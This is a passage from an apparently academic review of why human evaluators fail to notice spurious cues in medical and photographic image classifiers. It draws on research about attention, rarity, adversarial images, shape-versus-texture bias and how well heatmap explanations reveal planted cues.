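To measure reluctance, Nartker and colleagues included trials without an extra object and applied signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how readily they say "yes". Let H be the proportion of people who say "yes" when the object is there (hits) and F the proportion who say "yes" when it isn't (false alarms). Then

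sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means people are biased towards answering "no". In one experiment, H was 0.71 and F was 0.073, which gives a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of 0.45, so people could detect the object fairly well but were cautious about reporting it.

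An evaluator who reports nothing odd may therefore have registered more than she says. This has limited practical value, because only someone who already suspects the cue would ask a question specific enough to bring the information out. The displays were also very brief, whereas an evaluator can look at an X-ray for as long as she likes.

### Does expertise help?

Expertise could make people notice more or less. Experts find the main task easier, which should leave them more attention for other things, but they also learn which parts of an image to ignore. Wu and Wolfe describe looking at less of the image as a general sign of expertise. In one study they cite, radiologists searched an average of 26% of the lung tissue, yet the part they searched contained 75% of the nodules. Searching this way is efficient for finding nodules, but it doesn't help with finding cues elsewhere in the image,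 such as a hospital tag.

*The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023) compared 40 professional fingerprint analysts with 40 novices. Each person judged whether the two prints in each of six pairs came from the same source, and the last pair contained a gorilla. For half of each group, the gorilla was 1 cm tall and in a smudged or unremarkable area near the edge of a print. For the other half, it covered nearly the whole print and looked like thickened ridges. The table lists the results of several experiments that Hults and colleagues reviewed, followed by how many people noticed each gorilla.

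| Unexpected thing | Less experienced people who noticed | More experienced people who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla in a CT scan | 0% of 25 people without medical training | 17% of 24 radiologists |
| Gun on a dashboard in a simulated traffic stop | about 42% of police trainees | about 67% of experienced officers |
| Disconnected oxygen supply in a resuscitation video | 20% of 56 people with basic or no training | 30% of 43 experts |
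| Patient's head moving in a video of surgery | 83% of 46 medical students | 42% of 31 anaesthetists |
| Leaking catheter in the same video | 39% of 46 medical students | 23% of 31 anaesthetists |
| Small gorilla at the edge of a fingerprint | 20% of 20 novices | 30% of 20 analysts |
| Large gorilla across a fingerprint | 45% of 20 novices | 10% of 20 analysts |

Many of these samples are small, and some of the differences, including the one for the small gorilla, could easily be due to chance. Hults and colleagues draw no conclusion about expertise from the gorilla in the CT scan because so few people noticed it.

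Haste and incompetence don't explain why analysts missed the large gorilla. Across both conditions, analysts matched 93% of the pairs correctly, compared with 69% for novices, and spent 108 seconds on the last pair, compared with 55. Robson and Tangen think the analysts had learned to ignore the thickness of the ridges, which changes with finger pressure. The analysts were also about 21 years older on average, and inattentional blindness can increase with age. Robson and Tangen reply that age should have had the same effect with both gorillas, but the gap between analysts and novices differed significantly between the two. The result is still fragile, because the difference between analysts and novices was no longer significant when they counted only people who mentioned the gorilla unprompted while looking at the prints.

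Further experience within a profession seems to make little difference. In the study by Williams and colleagues, neither years of experience nor the number of chest scans read per week predicted who would find the breast mass, and specialists in chest imaging did no better than other radiologists. Hults and colleagues describe a survey in which 699 anaesthetists and trainees saw a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart. Only 4.9% reported the gorilla, and experienced and inexperienced respondents differed little.

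These results would make sense if training teaches people both what to notice, such as guns for police officers, and what to ignore, such as ridge thickness for fingerprint analysts. Spurious cues are, by definition, irrelevant to the task, so experts may have learned to ignore many of them. A radiologist may be less likely than a layperson to notice the style of the side markers that DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 networks used. This prediction is based on the fingerprint result and would need its own experiment. Once she noticed the markers, the radiologist would still have the advantage of knowing that their style has nothing to do with the disease.

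### Rare targets

People also miss targets they are looking for when those targets are rare. Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this in 2005 by varying how often a target appeared. When half of the displays contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% of the displays did, they missed 30%.

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later demonstrations with letters, driving hazards, baggage X-rays, mammograms and skin lesions. The effect can occur even in searches that are normally very easy, such as finding a horizontal line among vertical ones.

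One explanation is that people who rarely encounter a target demand more evidence before they say "yes". In an invented example where d′ is 2.5, people with a neutral criterion (c = 0) miss 11% of the targets and raise a false alarm on 11% of the other displays. If c rises to 0.75, they miss 31% of the targets, but false alarms fall to 2%. Their ability to tell targets from distractors is unchanged. Out of 1,000 displays, ten of which contain a target, total errors fall from about 106 to about 26. The stricter criterion therefore suits someone who wants to be right as often as possible, but it is a poor choice when misses have serious consequences.

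*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for responding shifted towards "no" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

The other explanation is that people give up sooner when targets are rare. In Guided Search, each correct "no" answer shortens the next search a little, and rare targets produce long runs of these answers. The adjustments in Wolfe's simulation balance at 8% misses if half of the displays contain a target. If only 1% do, misses are too rare to offset the correct "no" answers, and searches would keep getting shorter. But people in the 2005 experiment still found 70% of targets that rare, so they can't have been adjusting by a fixed amount.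 *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects the quitting explanation for searches in moving displays.

In many experiments, people are told after each trial whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback makes the shift in criterion larger. They therefore warn that laboratory studies may overestimate the effect in workplaces where such feedback is uncommon. Shifts also tended to be larger in smaller studies, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

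In some tasks, removing the feedback reverses the effect. When people sort items one at a time into two categories and one category becomes rare, they start to put borderline items into it. An evaluator who rarely sees a real fault might similarly start to treat harmless cues as suspicious. In search tasks, the bias towards "no" is generally smaller without feedback but still present, although it disappeared in recent experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells.

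Most of the evidence concerns targets in 2–5% of displays, but faults can be much rarer. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs used data from a game in which players inspect luggage for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items appearing more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs report in *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) that the detection rate followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered it by roughly the same number of percentage points.

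The frequency of each individual item mattered in the game, and evaluators could face a similar problem. Even if many models rely on a spurious cue of one kind or another, any particular cue may be very rare.

Rarity would also make it harder to link a cue to the model's outputs. Suppose an engineer reviews 200 X-rays, only two of which have the tag, and has to notice both before she can see a pattern. If she misses 7% of tags, her chance of noticing both is 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.86. If she misses 30%, it falls to 0.49. These miss rates come from the 2005 experiment, in which people knew what the target was, so her real chances are probably worse. The low-prevalence effect is well established for known targets, among professionals as well as students, but extending it to cues that nobody has described is an analogy.

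### Finding one fault and missing the next

Finding one abnormality can make people less likely to find another in the same image. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes a CT scan on which the radiologist reported that a kidney cancer had spread to the lungs and lymph nodes but missed its spread to the pancreas. The paper also cites a review of 1,269 errors at a US Army medical centre, which attributed 22% of them to satisfaction of search.

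That figure doesn't show that finding the first abnormality caused the radiologist to miss the second, since the radiologist might have missed it anyway. To test this, researchers have to compare how often people find the same abnormality with and without another one present. Hults and colleagues cite experiments by Kevin Berbaum and colleagues as evidence that noticing one abnormality can make people less likely to notice others.

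People may well miss a second target because they stop searching once they have found the first. The first target may also continue to take up attention that they need to find the second. People's scores on tests of vigilance and attention help predict who will miss a second target, but they hardly predict who will notice an unexpected object, according to a meta-analysis of 38 articles that Hults and colleagues describe. An organisation might therefore be able to use these tests to select evaluators who keep searching after the first fault, but the tests wouldn't identify people who notice what nobody expected.

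Satisfaction of search may have contributed to the misses in the breast-mass experiment, because the scan also contained 11 lung nodules. But nearly all the radiologists with the checklist found the mass even though the same nodules were present, so the nodules can't be the whole explanation.

An evaluator who stops looking after finding one cue could miss others, because models often rely on several at once. DeGrave and colleagues' networks, for example, relied on both side markers and body position. An engineer who discovers the markers might remove them from the images, retrain the network and never check for body position.

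We can't infer how likely this is from the radiology experiments, because they involved two abnormalities in one image, and a model's second cue may appear in different images from the first. Finding a cue could also make the engineer more vigilant. People who notice one unexpected object often start looking for others, which is why Hults and colleagues accept only the first such object as a test of inattentional blindness. After finding the tag, she might check the corners of every X-ray for other markings but still not think to check whether the backgrounds are blurred.

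## Which cues do models use that people cannot see or do not use?

An evaluator would recognise a hospital tag at once if someone pointed to it, but other cues are harder to recognise. A model might use a faint pattern of pixels, spread over the whole image, that people can't see or can't make sense of. It might also use something visible that people could use but don't, such as the colour of one part of an object. Both are perceptual mismatches, meaning differences between the cues people see or tend to use and the cues a model uses. Evaluators miss them at different steps, because they can't see an invisible pattern however hard they look, but may see a colour without connecting it with the model's answers.

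### Images that fool networks

An adversarial image is one designed to make a network misclassify it. One method calculates how a small change to each pixel of an ordinary photograph would affect the score of a wrong class, then shifts the pixels slightly to raise that score. In a well-known example, the result still looks like a panda, but the network classifies it as a gibbon. Other methods produce "fooling" images that look like television static or abstract patterns, but that a network labels "robin" or "electric guitar" with high confidence.

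*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) suggests that people can identify at least some of what networks respond to in fooling images. In the hardest experiment, people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 fooling images, and about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than guessing would predict. If people couldn't tell what networks respond to in these images, there would be cues that no evaluator could identify by looking.

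Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data. The 90% included everyone who matched the network on at least two of the 48 images, plus half of those who matched it on exactly one. People who guess will often do that well. A guesser has a 1/48 chance of a match on each image, so the chance of exactly k matches is

P(k) = C(48, k) × (1/48)^k × (47/48)^(48 − k)

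where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 48. This gives 37.2% for one match and 26.4% for two or more, so the same method would count about 45% of blindfolded people as agreeing with the network. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for a guesser. None of the 335 participants matched it on half of them.

An average of 10% is still well above chance, but a few images account for much of it. For instance, the fooling image for "chain-link fence" looks like a chain-link fence. With many others, people could use a colour or a curve to rule out some of the labels. To test this, Dujmović and colleagues showed 200 people ten of the images, with four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were drawn at random from the original 48, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also fitted something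 visible in the image, they chose it only 28.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. For example, the network labelled an image containing a bright orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The network was more than 99% confident with 1,000 labels to choose from.

Dujmović and colleagues also made static-like images, and people agreed with the networks' labels for these no more often than chance. In another experiment, they selected images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. Two networks agreed on such an image more than 90% of the time, but a person and a network agreed only about 10% of the time when the other labels were plausible. So networks share some cues with each other that they don't share with people.

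The cues may be visible to people. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that differences in visual acuity are the main explanation, because some attacks change only an object's colour or pose. People can see these changes but still call the object by the same name.

Subtle perturbations that mislead networks can also influence people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked. Both might show an omelette, one altered to push networks towards the answer "cat" and the other towards "truck". No pixel changed by more than a set limit, from 2 to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. People had to say which picture looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Their answers leaned the same way as the networks', even at the lowest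 limit. They can't simply have been picking the more distorted picture, because the same pair drew different answers to the two questions.

The effect is reliable but tiny. At the lowest limit, people's choices matched the direction of the change in 52% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. A network that had played no part in producing the images matched it in 85.3%. These people registered more than they would report, as did many of Nartker and colleagues' participants who said they had noticed nothing. Veerabadran and colleagues needed nearly 400 people and a very specific question to detect the effect, so it wouldn't help a single evaluator find the cue.

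Veerabadran and colleagues cite a proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that networks are vulnerable to adversarial images because they use features that predict the class without causing it. If so, the same features probably also contribute to a network's answers on ordinary photographs, which gives evaluators a reason to consider adversarial images even though they are artificial.

### Fine and coarse detail

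Networks and people also use different levels of detail. Vision scientists describe detail by its spatial frequency, the number of cycles from light to dark and back that fit across an image. Broad shapes have low frequencies and fine textures have high ones. An octave is a doubling of frequency.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, asked 14 people and 76 networks to sort grey, low-contrast photographs into 16 categories. They added noise to the photographs in one of seven frequency bands at a time and worked out how much noise it took to bring accuracy down to 50%. If a little noise in a band is enough, recognition is sensitive to that band. They then fitted a bell curve to each observer's sensitivity:

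f(x) = A exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here x is the band number, and each step in x is one octave. The width of the curve at half its height is 2σ√(ln 4), or about 2.35σ. This width was 1.00 octave for people and ranged from 2.30 to 5.98 octaves for the networks. A hypothetical curve centred on 20 cycles per image would cover frequencies from about 14 to 28 if it were one octave wide, and from 5 to 80 if it were four octaves wide.

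An evaluator might therefore easily recognise the dog in a noisy photograph and not suspect that the noise could change the model's answer. However, the width of the curve doesn't directly show which cues a network uses, because noise could disrupt the network in ways other than hiding useful information. Subramanian and colleagues also acknowledge that, in people, adding noise to a band gives different results from removing the band.

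Some of the networks had been trained on adversarial images, which makes a network harder to fool. The more of this training a network had, the wider its frequency band became, and the network with the widest band had been trained this way. Making a network more like people in how hard it is to fool can therefore make its frequency band less like theirs.

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, removed fine detail instead of adding noise. They prepared 720 breast-screening exams at nine levels of blur, from none to severe. Ten radiologists read each exam once, at a random level, while networks judged every exam at every level. To separate the effect of the blur from everything else that influences a diagnosis, Makino and colleagues used the model

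P("malignant") = logistic(b + μ + γ + ν)

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The term b depends on the type of lesion, μ on the individual case and ν on the reader. The remaining term, γ, is the effect of a given level of blur on a given type of lesion.

Blurring the images made it harder for both radiologists and networks to diagnose microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium. For soft tissue lesions such as masses, blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists but made the networks less confident and less accurate. The networks were apparently using fine detail that the radiologists ignored. This difference disappeared when Makino and colleagues pooled the two types of lesion, so a comparison of overall performance would not have shown it.

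Seven radiologists also marked the most suspicious regions in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside the marked regions harmed the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. Someone who checked a network's diagnosis by studying only the lesion would therefore miss cues the network relied on.

The radiologists didn't use the fine detail that the blurring removed, though they could probably see most of it. According to earlier work that Makino and colleagues cite, radiologists notice blur of 0.4 mm or more, and only three of the blur levels were milder than that. Networks trained on blurred images distinguished malignant soft tissue lesions about as well as before, so they didn't strictly need the detail either, although the data included only about 30 of these malignant lesions.

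Radiologists may be able to use fine detail when they have nothing else to go on. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, used four filters of different strengths to remove the coarse information from mammograms, which they then showed to 34 radiologists. Filtering didn't improve overall performance, and two of the filters made it worse. With the other two, the radiologists got better at identifying mammograms of women who had no visible lesion but would develop cancer two to three years later. These two filters weren't adjacent in strength, so the result needs replication.

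### Patients' race in X-rays

Sometimes researchers can tell that an image contains a cue without being able to say what it is. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For X-rays, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, and it stayed high when the images came from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. One dataset consisted of hand X-rays, like the ones the engineer with the bone-age network is checking.

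Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, the patients' diagnoses at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build 0.65. The information wasn't confined to one part of the image or one range of frequencies. A ninth of the image was usually enough for almost the same performance, and networks still did well on images with so little coarse information left that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. Covering the regions that attribution maps highlighted reduced performance, but the AUC remained at 0.67 or more.

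An engineer could test whether a model relies on a hospital tag by pasting the tag onto other images, but she can't do that with a cue that nobody has isolated. A heatmap wouldn't help much either if the information is spread throughout the image.

Gichoya and colleagues didn't formally test whether radiologists could predict race, so the claim that people can't see the cue depends on professional opinion. They also trained the networks to predict race. This shows that the information is available, but not that a network trained to diagnose disease relies on it. They suspect that diagnostic networks do, because other studies have found that such networks perform worse for some racial groups, but those differences in performance could have other causes.

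The result may not hold for every type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted race less accurately and didn't generalize well to another institution. They seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differed between the groups.

### Visible cues that people don't learn to use

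Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, studied cues that people can see easily. They invented five categories of object for people to learn from examples. Each object consisted of 30 to 55 coloured patches in five straight segments, and the arrangement of the segments gave it its shape. Each category had its own shape and also a second cue, which differed from task to task:

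- Patch location: one patch of a particular colour always appeared at a particular location.
- Segment colour: one of the five segments always had a particular colour.
- Patch size: the patches had a particular average size.
- Overall colour: all the patches had the same colour.

Twenty-five people did each task. They saw an image for one second, chose a category and then found out whether they were right. After every 60 training images, they took a test with 40 new images and no feedback. The test had four types of image, and each person's accuracy on each type showed which cue they had learned.

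| Test image | Uses shape | Uses the second cue | Uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues indicate the same category | High | High | High |
| The cues conflict (the shape counts as correct) | High | Low | Medium |
| Only the shape is informative | High | Low | High |
| Only the second cue is informative | Low | High | High |

At first, shape and a second cue each predicted the category perfectly. People relied on shape when the second cue was patch location, segment colour or patch size. When only the second cue was informative, their average accuracy in these tasks was between 20% and 24%, compared with 20% for guessing among five categories.

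Malhotra and colleagues then repeated the tasks with new participants, but only 80% of the training images had an informative shape, while the second cue was always right. People still relied on shape rather than the more reliable cue, and their accuracy with patch location, segment colour or patch size alone was between 18% and 24%, again no better than chance.

Overall colour was the exception. When colour and shape were equally informative, 13 people relied mainly on colour and 12 on shape. When colour was more informative, 18 relied on colour and 7 on shape. Malhotra and colleagues found that people generally learned only one of the two cues, even though learning both would have been the best strategy.

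Malhotra and colleagues gave the same tasks to ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which applies small filters across an image. It relied mainly on the second cue, and almost exclusively once that cue was more informative than shape. They tried to prevent this by starting from a version that had already learned to favour shape. Even when they froze 49 of its 50 layers, it favoured the second cue whenever that cue was more informative.

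Malhotra and colleagues tested whether people overlooked the other cues only because shape was available. They scattered the segments so that shape was no longer informative and only one cue was left to learn, with a separate group of ten participants for each cue. In a further experiment with new groups, they told people what the cue was, showed them examples with it highlighted, displayed each image for three seconds instead of one, and offered a larger bonus.

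| Only informative cue | Accuracy when people had to discover the cue | Result when people knew the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Overall colour | 98.67% | not tested |
| Patch size | 52.40% | above chance |
| Segment colour | 21.47% | at chance |
| Patch location | 17.47% | at chance |

The network learned all four cues. The groups of people were small, but if even one person in ten had mastered a cue and the others had guessed, average accuracy would have been about 28%. So probably no one mastered segment colour or patch location in the first of these two experiments.

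Malhotra and colleagues think the task overloaded people's memory. To work out which segment colour goes with which category, someone has to remember five colours from each image, compare them with those in earlier images of the same category and eliminate the ones that don't recur. Learning a single colour for the whole object requires far less memory.

### Not learning a cue and not noticing it

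The participants in *Feature blindness* could see the cues, despite the paper's title. In a pilot study, people looked at a highlighted patch in one image and then clicked on the same position in another. They were typically off by only a quarter of a patch's width, so they could see a single patch, attend to it and remember where it was.

Someone could also notice that red segments keep appearing without knowing which category they belong to. Malhotra and colleagues tested whether people could classify the images but didn't ask what they had noticed. In terms of the four steps of noticing, people could see the cue, and those who knew what it was had good reason to attend to it, but they failed to link it to the categories. They seem to have failed almost completely, since a person who had learned only that red means the first category could have scored 40% by recognising that category and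 guessing among the other four.

The engineer's task is easier in some respects, because she can study the X-rays side by side for as long as she likes and only has to connect one tag with one answer. But nobody has told her what the cue is. The experiments therefore don't show how often she would miss the tag. User studies in which people try to discover a model's cue from explanations test this more directly.

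The results show that a feature can attract attention without people learning to use it as a cue. Colour guides attention better than almost anything else, and people quickly learned the overall colour, but they didn't learn the colour of a segment. One reason may be that a red segment doesn't stand out among four segments in other colours. But people who knew that segment colour was the cue didn't learn it either, so directing their attention to it wasn't enough.

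### Shape and texture

Malhotra and colleagues' networks are old by now, and so is the broader claim that people recognise objects by shape while networks use texture. It became popular in 2018, when Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The standard measure is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. In this test, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), people choose the shape about 95% of the time, whereas ResNet-50 and similar networks choose the texture in 70–80% of trials.

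More recent work has found serious problems with the test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that gets the shape right for 8% of the images and the texture right for 2% has the same shape bias, 0.8, as one that scores 80% and 20%. A network's shape bias can therefore rise simply because it got worse at recognising texture.

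Many of the textures are also hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures from the original test and from their own replacement for it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people's agreement with one another about the textures was 0.29 for the original test and 0.80 for the replacement. People may therefore appear to prefer shape partly because they couldn't identify some of the textures.

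Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticize the original experiment because its images put the texture in the background as well as on the object, which gives networks more texture to use. In addition, the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. *Visual Anagrams* reports that shape-bias scores go up when researchers remove the texture from the background, even though the shapes are the same.

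Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, rather than using conflicting cues, and measured how much of their original accuracy 20 people and various networks retained. They disrupted texture by smoothing the surfaces, and local shape (small contours and parts) by cutting the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces.

A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Losing local shape also hurt people's accuracy the most, but they kept 76%. Modern training methods raised the same network's figure to 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, reached 65%. ResNet-50's main weakness was therefore its dependence on local shape rather than texture, and better training closed most of the gap with people. As with the blurred mammograms, some of the remaining loss may occur because shuffled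 images are unfamiliar.

These figures are for everyday photographs. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. Newer photograph classifiers use shape, but an engineer could easily be wrong to assume that her medical network does too.

### Are newer models closer to people?

Training can make networks rely more on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks whose training imitated the development of human vision. One version reached a shape bias of 0.83, close to the 0.88 typical of children aged four to six, but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. Networks trained this way had a stronger shape bias than any other current model in the comparison, including large vision-language models. *Language Guidance for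 Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still favour texture, but that language guidance during training shifts them towards shape. Both studies used tests that pit shape against texture, so the criticisms of those tests may apply to them.

Another approach is to compare mistakes. If a model and a person use the same cues, they should tend to fail on the same images. Simple agreement is misleading here, because two observers who are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of images by chance alone. Researchers therefore use error consistency:

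κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two observers agreed on 91% of the images, κ would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure and a related one to distorted photographs, grouped by how difficult people found them. Vision-language models matched people's errors most consistently across the difficulty levels, but no model's errors matched people's as closely as people's errors matched one another's. Burgert and colleagues also found that models trained on both images and language came closest to people.

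Researchers disagree about whether greater accuracy makes models more like people. *MAPS* (Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 networks with people who saw each image for a tenth of a second. The more accurate a network was, the more closely its pattern of success and failure resembled theirs (correlation 0.90).

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compares attribution maps for a large set of networks with the parts of images that people, in an online game, highlighted as important for recognising an object. Up to a point, more accurate networks matched people better, and the best match accounted for about half of the variation in people's maps. Beyond that point, the match got rapidly worse as accuracy increased. These more accurate networks made more use of backgrounds and even watermarks, which people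 considered unimportant.

The two findings may be compatible. A network can fail on the same images as people while using different parts of them. Muzellec and colleagues' 11 networks also may not have gone far beyond the point where Linsley and colleagues' trend reversed. The choice of attribution method could matter too. Muzellec and colleagues tried 12 and found that the attribution maps differed far more between methods than between separately trained copies of a network.

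How human-like a network appears also depends on the measure. The network that best matched people's maps was trained on adversarial images, but Subramanian and colleagues found that this training made networks less like people in the frequencies they used. *MAME* (2025) similarly reports that models are closer to people in high-level visual features than in low-level ones.

The reliance on watermarks and backgrounds is probably the most important of these findings for an evaluator, because these cues are often visible but seem irrelevant. This reliance isn't inevitable, since Linsley and colleagues brought networks closer to people by training them to use the parts of images that people had highlighted. Most of these comparisons used image classifiers with published weights, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

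People can also use a cue that a model's answers don't reflect. For example, people can judge the slant of a surface from how its texture changes with distance, although their judgements are biased. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports that vision-language models fail at this task, even though measurements inside four of them showed that their image-processing components had captured information about the slant. The failure seems to arise when the models turn that information into words. Finding a cue inside a model therefore does not show that its answers depend on that cue.

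## Do explanations reveal a cue that nobody told the evaluator about?

An explanation of the bone-age network's answers might lead the engineer to the hospital tag even if she would never have noticed it on the X-rays. Researchers have exposed spurious cues this way before. In a well-known demonstration, a heatmap revealed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But practitioners given similar explanations often struggle to find such cues. Adebayo and colleagues attribute these conflicting results to the fact that, in the successful demonstrations, someone often already knew about or suspected the cue.

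An evaluator can miss a cue because the explanation doesn't highlight it, or because she doesn't notice or understand what the explanation highlights. How carefully she looks matters only if the explanation highlights the cue, so we need to know how often it does.

### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues first compared explanations without involving any people. They had networks that relied on a planted cue (the tag, the stripes or the blurred background) and normal networks that didn't, as well as images with and without the cue. They made heatmaps with four attribution methods:

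- The gradient method scores each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would affect the output.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image.
- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one.
- Guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it works backwards through the network.

They measured how similar two heatmaps were with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and below 0.005 for unrelated photographs. They call values of 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. They then made three comparisons.

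- For a known cue, they compared the faulty network's heatmap of an image containing the cue with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the cue. A high value means that the method works.
- For an unknown cue, they compared the faulty and normal networks' heatmaps of images without the cue. A high value is bad, because nothing in the faulty network's heatmaps would worry an evaluator.
- For false alarms, they compared the two networks' heatmaps of images with the cue. A high value is bad here too, because the normal network would appear to rely on a cue that it ignores.

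The table gives the average similarities for bone age. The first three methods had similar scores, so they share a column.

| Comparison | Tag: first three methods | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: first three methods | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue (higher is better) | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown cue (lower is better) | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
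| False alarm (lower is better) | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

A heatmap of a tagged X-ray will probably highlight the tag, but a heatmap of an X-ray with a blurred background will barely highlight the blur.

But an engineer who sees the tag highlighted may learn almost nothing about whether the network uses it. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal network's heatmaps with the ideal heatmap for a network that relies on the tag. In a task with photographs of dogs, the normal network's heatmaps had a similarity to the ideal of 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for the network that did rely on the tag. With the gradient method, the normal network's heatmaps were closer to the ideal.

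The figures for unknown cues are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of untagged images don't reveal that a network relies on the tag. Yet the similarity between that network's heatmaps and a normal network's was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own standard, so the heatmaps did differ. The engineer couldn't use this difference, because she has no normal network to compare hers with. Even if she had one, a difference wouldn't show that her network relies on the tag, because two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much.

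Concept scores gave fewer false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues supplied examples of the cue, the scores distinguished the faulty networks from the normal ones for the tag and the stripes, but not for the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the networks for any of the three cues, so an engineer who did the same would see nothing wrong.

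Explanations that rank training images by influence could even make the faulty network look better than the normal one. For all three cues, when the test image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too. But researchers commonly check such rankings by seeing whether the top images belong to the same class as the test image. In the training data, the tag appears only on pre-puberty X-rays, so a network that matches tags will do very well on this check.

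Software that proposes its own concepts doesn't require the evaluator to think of the cue, but it can still miss it. One such method cuts images into segments and tests each segment as a possible concept. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images that Adebayo and colleagues tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. The stripes are probably the most conspicuous of the three cues to people, so an automatic method can miss a cue that a person might notice.

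### Is the blur really invisible?

Adebayo and colleagues call the blur "non-visible", but they report no experiment in which people tried to see it. The label seems to be their own judgement, and elsewhere they call the blur only "non-pronounced". People might well have seen it, since radiologists can notice blur in mammograms and a property that doesn't guide attention can still be visible.

Researchers could easily find out by showing people pairs of images, one with a blurred background and one without, and asking which is which. If people did no better than chance, the label would be correct. If they could tell the images apart when asked but never mentioned the blur unprompted, the blur would be visible but easy to overlook. The difference matters because telling evaluators to check the sharpness of the background could help with a cue that is easy to overlook, but not with one that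 nobody can see.

The poor scores for blur in the table come from a formula that compared the heatmaps, not from people's judgments. By that measure, the heatmaps failed to highlight the blurred region. An appendix to the paper lists similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same known-cue comparison with blur, with no explanation for the discrepancy. The concept scores also failed, which is separate evidence that blur is hard to detect with these methods.

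A heatmap shows where a cue is but not which property of that region matters. The location is usually enough to identify a tag. If the cue is background blur, however, even a perfect heatmap would highlight the whole background, and an evaluator might reasonably conclude that the network was using the grass or furniture behind the dog.

### Is the heatmap or the reader at fault?

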